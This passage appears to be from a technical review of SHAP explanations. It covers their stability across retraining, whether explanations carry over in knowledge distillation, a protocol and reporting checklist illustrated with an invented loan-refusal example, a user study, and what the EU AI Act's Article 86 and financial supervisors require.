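Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained networks of the same design repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate, which controls how many units training switches off at random. They then trained a simple classifier to look at a SHAP map and decide which of two networks it came from. If the classifier is right with probability $M$, their consistency score for the pair is

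$$C = 1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

so guessing gives 1 and perfect identification gives 0. For networks that detect fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays, average consistency was 0.33, which corresponds to a classifier that is right about 83% of the time. For most networks trained on handwritten digits, it was below 0.1. Support vector machines, an older and less random type of model, scored 0.94.

These results show that retraining changes SHAP maps in a way that a classifier can detect, but not that the change is large. Suppose one network always gives a corner pixel a value of 0.001 and the other always gives it 0.002. The classifier could identify every map and consistency would be 0, although no user would care about the difference. Distillation may therefore have succeeded even if a classifier can tell a teacher's maps from its student's.

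Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured the disagreement by correlating the SHAP rankings of models that predict the same class. The average correlation was 0.55 for pairs of neural networks, 0.72 for pairs of tree-based models, and 0.83 for pairs of linear models. For pairs of neural networks, 34% of comparisons were below 0.5. Between a neural network and a tree-based model, the average was 0.51 and 49% of comparisons were below 0.5, so a student's explanation may differ more from its teacher's when the two are different types of model, for reasons unrelated to distillation. The models agreed on the predicted class but not necessarily on its probability, and sampling noise may account for some of the disagreement.

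Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, explain why correlated features are a particular problem when features are ranked by overall importance, such as average absolute SHAP value. If two features are interchangeable, some training runs produce a good model that relies more on the first, and others produce one that relies more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must put different features first for different runs. A ranking can stay the same across runs only if it ties the two features. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%.

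Caraker and colleagues' formulas show that the size of the effect depends on the type of model. In boosted trees, the feature that happens to be chosen first can receive $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the feature it is correlated with, where $\rho$ is the correlation. That is about five times as much when $\rho = 0.9$. For neural networks, they say the ratio depends on the starting weights.

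Switching to conditional SHAP does not always help, as Caraker and colleagues prove for features with equal causal effects. In the two-feature example, if $a$ and $b$ are equal in only 90% of cases, the conditional SHAP values are (0.3, 0.2) for the teacher and (0.2, 0.3) for the student. The gap is much smaller than under marginal SHAP, but the teacher and student still rank the features in opposite orders.

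Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models. This is a sensible way to describe what a training procedure tends to produce, but it does not explain one existing teacher. If a company has deployed a network that relies on $a$, the average would wrongly suggest that $a$ and $b$ matter equally in that network.

### Training a student to match explanations

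If ordinary distillation does not determine which features the student uses, the training objective can include the explanation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} + \lambda\,\bigl(1 - \cos(E_{\text{teacher}}, E_{\text{student}})\bigr)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}$ is the ordinary distillation loss, $E$ is a network's explanation of the class that the teacher predicts, and $\lambda$ sets how much the explanations count. Unlike XDistillation, this changes the network that makes the predictions, and it adds no parameters. Cosine similarity also means that the student is not penalised for having a map with a different overall scale. The explanations came from Grad-CAM and from B-cos networks, not SHAP.

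Grad-CAM matching trains a student to produce explanations like its teacher's, so it should be judged by whether the student's behaviour also changes. On the bird pictures with reversed backgrounds, ordinary students of four designs scored between 20.5% and 27.5%, while students trained with Grad-CAM matching scored between 32.2% and 37.8%. Agreement with the teacher rose from 55–59% to 64–69%. The matched students still relied heavily on the background, since they all scored below 50%.

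Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared two teachers, one with 75.7% of its explanation inside boxes drawn around the objects and the other with 65.0%. Students trained without explanation matching scored 60.1% and 58.9%, so the choice of teacher made little difference. With explanation matching, the students scored 71.1% and 60.3%. This dependence on the teacher is stronger evidence of transfer than a high similarity score for a single teacher-student pair.

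Another option is to train the student to match its teacher's gradients. *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026) cites earlier work in which gradient matching made students inherit more of their teacher's mechanisms. Gradients describe how a network responds to small changes, so this method trains the student directly on part of the teacher's behaviour.

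### Maps that land on the object

Some studies instead test whether a compressed network's explanation still highlights the right object. In *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) distilled a ResNet-152 into a ResNet-34 and measured how much of each Grad-CAM map fell inside human-drawn outlines. When the teacher's probabilities made up 10% of the training loss, this share was 4.0% higher than for the undistilled ResNet-34. At 90%, a related score based on the most highlighted pixels fell by 26.8%, and accuracy fell by 2.3%.

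Czufarow and Babin conclude that the weight on the teacher matters much more than the temperature, but their own figures make this less certain. At a weight of 50%, raising the temperature from 1 to 4 turned a gain of 5.9% in the first measure into a loss of at least 4.7%. They also report only one result for each setting, so it is hard to tell how much of either effect is due to chance.

Their scores also do not measure similarity to the teacher. If a teacher relies on the background, a student that copies it perfectly will have a map that misses the object. A more relevant finding is that ResNet-34 students had nearly the same scores whether they learned from a convolutional network or a transformer, which suggests that the student's design influenced the scores more than its teacher did.

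A map can also get worse because the explainer stops working properly. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that heavy pruning of medical-image networks sometimes left Grad-CAM maps diffuse or nearly blank. The gradients Grad-CAM uses to weight the parts of its map had collapsed, even where the networks kept substantial internal activity. An explainer that uses only outputs, such as Kernel SHAP, would not fail in this way.

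### A protocol for comparing two networks

The procedure below uses marginal SHAP because it is meant to check whether the student responds to the same features as the teacher.

1. Match the scores and settings. Explain the class that the teacher predicts in both networks. Use either the probability or the logit minus the average logit, and use the same choice for both. Keep the image regions, background population and number of coalitions the same.

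2. Compare the outputs. Report how often the two networks choose the same class and how much their probabilities differ. Then run both on the same few hundred masked inputs. If they agree closely on real inputs but not on masked ones, the SHAP gap comes from the masked inputs, and the analyst should check whether anything like them could occur in use.

3. Subtract the noise. Run SHAP at least twice on each network, using new random draws each time. Let $D_{TS}$ be the mean squared difference between a teacher's run and a student's run, $D_{TT}$ the difference between two runs on the teacher, and $D_{SS}$ the difference between two runs on the student. For independent, unbiased estimates, the corrected gap is

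$$D = D_{TS} - \tfrac{1}{2}(D_{TT} + D_{SS})$$

The correction works because $D_{TS}$ includes the noise of one run on each network, while $D_{TT}$ and $D_{SS}$ each include the noise of two runs on the same network, so the average of $D_{TT}$ and $D_{SS}$ estimates the noise in $D_{TS}$. If the three differences are 0.027, 0.008 and 0.012, the corrected gap is 0.017. Averaging over many inputs makes the correction more reliable. Using the same random draws for both networks cancels some of the noise, but this formula would then subtract too much, so the analyst should instead repeat the paired run with new draws and see how much the difference varies.

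4. Compare the gap with those of retrained copies. A gap of 0.017 means little until the analyst knows how far other networks are from the same teacher.

| Network compared with the teacher | What the gap measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Second teacher, trained from a new seed | Distance between two equally good teachers | 0.015 |
| Student trained without a teacher | Distance that remains after learning the same task | 0.024 |
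| Student of an unrelated teacher | Distance that remains after any distillation | 0.023 |
| The teacher's own student | Distance that remains after learning from this teacher | 0.017 |

With these invented figures, distillation has brought the student most of the way to the distance between two teachers, though its explanation still differs from its own teacher's. If the student's gap were also 0.023, the comparison would be no evidence that it had inherited anything specific to this teacher. The unrelated teacher is the control that Stanton and colleagues used for predictions. They explain why it is needed with an example of three independently trained models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The second must agree with the third on at least 70% of cases, while the first can agree with it on at most 60%, although neither learned from it. Each row should be an average over about five networks,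 with error bars that show the variation between networks, because testing more images cannot show how much a new training run would change the result.

5. Confirm the difference by intervention. Choose the feature with the largest gap, change it in the input to both networks, and compare the changes in their outputs. In the two-feature example, setting $b$ to 0 leaves the teacher's output at 1 and lowers the student's to 0. For a bird picture, the analyst can replace the water with land and make an equally large change elsewhere as a control. If only the student changes its answer, it relies on the background in a way that the teacher does not. If both respond alike, the SHAP gap must come from other combinations of features, and the analyst should not describe it as a difference in how the networks respond to that change.

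## Reporting a SHAP explanation to people who rely on it

The people who rely on a SHAP explanation are often not the ones who computed it. A loan officer, an auditor or a refused applicant did not choose the background data and usually can't rerun the program. Suppose a bank's neural network rates an applicant as too risky, and the bank sends this explanation:

> Main reasons for refusal: missed payments, monthly debt payments, income.

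A bank's ranked list of SHAP values for an applicant may be correct, but a reader can't tell from the list alone which output it explains, which people the bank compared the applicant with, or whether another run would give the same order.

### A checklist for the report

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that any report of a feature attribution should contain, though their list is not an agreed standard. The first three define the question: the model and its output score, the features, and the reference or background data. The next four cover the method: the value function, the choice of coalitions, the mathematical properties that hold, and the approximation error, including random seeds. The last three concern evidence: a sanity check such as weight randomisation, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known failure modes that apply.

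The item on features also covers the display, including whether the chart shows signed or absolute values and whether it rescales or clips them. In a chart of absolute values, a long record with one employer could look like a reason for refusal when it lowered the predicted risk.

The worked example, a tree model for credit risk, covers all ten items in one paragraph. It gives the correlation between income and debt-to-income ratio (0.71), which alerts readers to unrealistic combinations in the background data. It also reports no sampling error, which is true for its 1,000 reference rows but not for the full training distribution they represent.

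The checklist has no item for the conclusion that the report draws. Sarpong and Commey themselves list three conclusions that have appeared in applied papers and that attributions alone do not support:

- The feature caused the prediction.
- Raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution.
- One feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

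The first is partly defensible for marginal SHAP, which averages the effects of setting an input by hand, but it provides no information about causes in the applicant's life. The second is wrong even for a linear network. An eleventh item should therefore state the claim and the test that supports it.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a SHAP value does not reliably show whether raising the feature would raise the output. The item on failure modes should include this warning because an applicant who wants to know what to change needs it.

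### A specimen for a refused loan

The specimen below covers the ten items and the added one. Every number in it is invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Neural network trained on past loans. Its output is the probability of default, 0.34 for this applicant. The bank refuses loans above 0.20. |
| 2. Features | Six columns of the application form, with signed values and no rescaling |
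| 3. Background | All 20,000 applicants in 2025, with an estimated average output of 0.08 |
| 4. Value function | Marginal, with absent values taken from whole rows |
| 5. Coalitions | All 64 |
| 6. Properties | The values add up to 0.34 − 0.08 = 0.26. An input that the network ignores gets zero. |
| 7. Error | Five runs, each with 100 new background rows and a recorded seed |
| 8. Sanity check | Randomising the weights changed the values by far more than a rerun did |
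| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Direct tests in the next table. Changing each amount by 1% moved no SHAP value by more than 0.003. |
| 10. Known limits | Income and debt payments are correlated. A SHAP value does not show how the output responds to a change. |
| 11. Claim | Missed payments contributed most to the gap between this estimate and the average. Without them, the estimate would have been below the bank's limit. |

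The SHAP values are averages over the five runs. For the direct tests, the analyst changed one input, kept the others the same and ran the network again.

| Feature | Applicant's value | SHAP value | Standard deviation between runs | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | +0.110 | 0.007 | With 0, output 0.19 |
| Monthly debt payments | €900 | +0.072 | 0.006 | With €600, output 0.27 |
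| Income | €24,000 | +0.066 | 0.007 | With €27,000, output 0.34 |
| Loan amount | €15,000 | +0.030 | 0.003 | With €10,000, output 0.31 |
| Savings | €2,000 | −0.004 | 0.004 | With €4,000, output 0.34 |
| Years in current job | 6 | −0.014 | 0.002 | With 8, output 0.33 |

The bare list ranked debt payments above income. The gap between them is 0.006, and if its standard deviation between runs is 0.009, its 95% interval runs from about −0.005 to 0.017. That interval includes zero, so the order of the two features is uncertain. The sign of the value for savings is also uncertain.

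The bare list could also mislead the applicant about income. Someone who saw income among the main reasons might reasonably try to earn more before reapplying, but the direct test shows that a modest rise of €3,000 leaves the output at 0.34. Income's SHAP value doesn't reveal this. It is large because many people in the background earn much more, and the network rates them as safer.

Whoever controls the model or the background data can influence the explanation, so the report should also name who chose them.

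### What readers do with SHAP explanations

Krishna and colleagues (2022) found that data scientists had no shared way to choose between conflicting explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) studied a later step, the decisions people make when shown an explanation. Its 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health.

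Each case came with a risk score from a logistic regression or a boosted-tree model. Participants saw no explanation in some reviews and one of eight versions of SHAP in the others, but they weren't told which version. The screen charted the four features with the largest values and added short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants then chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

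The researchers trained neural networks to predict the SHAP values for all eight versions so that differences between programs wouldn't affect the comparison. The models they explained were not neural networks, so the results may not carry over to explanations of image or language models.

The table gives odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, 1 means no difference from having no explanation. In the clarity results, 1 is the average over all explanations.

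| What fills an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| The feature's mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Background rows (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Background values, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Values consistent with the present features (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
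| An altered case with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Rows with a chosen range of model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version of the SHAP explanation had a detectable effect on participants' accuracy, but the estimates are very uncertain. For conditional SHAP, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.68 to 1.44. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, that interval would correspond to between 73% and 85% with one. Explanations did not reliably save time either, and the version with a zero reference made the typical decision 16% slower.

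Confidence rose for several versions of the explanation. An odds ratio of 1.58 would turn a 50% chance of a higher confidence rating into about 61%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations "consistently" increased confidence, but this is too strong for marginal SHAP, whose odds ratio of 1.11 has a standard error of 0.14 and is compatible with no effect. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system more than its performance justifies.

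The two versions with the largest gains in confidence were also the least accurate by their own definitions. The neural network's top feature matched that of a long Kernel SHAP run in 63% of cases for conditional SHAP and 53% for the version based on altered cases, compared with 80% to 90% for the other six. Noise in the Kernel SHAP runs may explain some of the mismatch, but participants still seem to have gained confidence from explanations that often ranked the wrong feature first.

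The study also tested whether standard metrics predict how participants rated their confidence and the explanation's clarity in each case, after allowing for the case's difficulty. The metrics were deletion, insertion, stability and sparsity (how concentrated the credit is on a few features). None had a positive association with either rating, and sparser explanations went with lower confidence. The zero reference had the best deletion score but the worst clarity rating. The version using rows with outputs in a chosen range was the sparsest and had the best insertion score, but participants found it confusing.

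A good deletion score in item 9 therefore doesn't show that readers will understand the explanation. The study could not show which metrics predict better decisions, because no version improved the decisions. Its screen was also closer to the bare list than to the specimen, since it showed no background, error or direct test. It is still unknown whether a fuller report would help, and people might not read a longer one.

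### What Article 86 requires

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as the AI Act Service Desk publishes it, gives some people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system. The system must be listed in Annex III of the Act, but not under point 2. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

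A refused loan can fall under this article because systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade body Leaseurope notes. The bank that uses the system has the duty to explain, even if another company built it. The article does not mention SHAP or any other method.

It is less clear when people can start to use this right. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, but most of the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III apply only from 2 December 2027. An amending law introduced that delay, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards as part of the background. The law firm Steptoe points out that the amendment does not change the dates of other duties.

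Article 86 is not among the delayed rules, so it appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not start until December 2027. A bank could argue that the right to an explanation has no effect until then, and an applicant could reply that lawmakers would have delayed Article 86 too if they had wanted that. It is safer for the bank to prepare explanations now.

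### What financial supervisors have said

Financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models they use for critical activities, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements. Few supervisors have written specific rules. The paper reviews guidelines on managing model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States, and finds that many leave explainability implicit. Under the 2011 US guidance, for instance, business staff should be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs make no sense. In Switzerland, the supervisor FINMA made explainability a key point for banks in December 2024, according to cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system*.

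Guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, suggests that an insurer could be allowed to use a complex system if it also uses a tool such as Shapley values or LIME and recognises the tool's limits. If the risks are high or the tool is too limited, the insurer could consider a simpler model, much as Rudin recommends. For systems that nobody can explain well enough, the guidance suggests human oversight and other safeguards.

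Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would accept some loss of explainability in exchange for better performance, provided that firms manage the risks. They don't treat explainers as a complete solution. GRIP's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* lists the weaknesses their paper identifies, including unstable explanations and the lack of a ground truth to check them against.

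### Whether a local explanation is enough

Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that local explanations in their current form would be appropriate under the AI Act. They point to the result that an explanation of one prediction may reveal nothing substantial about a complex model. They also argue that a developer must not be able to invent an explanation, and that there should ideally be a way to verify or contest it.

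The insurance supervisors' approach implies a more permissive answer, which is to use the explanation and state its limits. The wording of Article 86 gives this some support, since the article concerns the decision and the system's role in it, and does not require an account of how the model treats other inputs. A correct SHAP value accurately describes one output relative to a stated background, even if it rules out very little about the rest of the model.

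However, someone who wants to contest a refusal or apply again needs to know what would have changed the decision, and SHAP values do not provide that. They also leave out the bank's limit of 0.20 and anything a loan officer did with the score, both of which are part of the decision. A list of SHAP values is therefore unlikely to be a meaningful explanation on its own, even if the bank computes it carefully.

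The direct tests fill much of this gap. Using the invented figures, the bank could write to the applicant:

> Our system estimated a 34% risk that you would not repay this loan. We refuse loans when this estimate is above 20%. Your three missed payments contributed most to the difference from the average applicant. With no missed payments and the same details otherwise, the estimate would have been 19%. An income of €27,000 would not have changed it.

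An auditor with access to the network can check the last two sentences by running it twice. The bank could also test a range of incomes and state where the result holds, similar to the guarantee Günther and colleagues propose for explanations. The full specimen would go to auditors and supervisors, who need more technical detail than customers.
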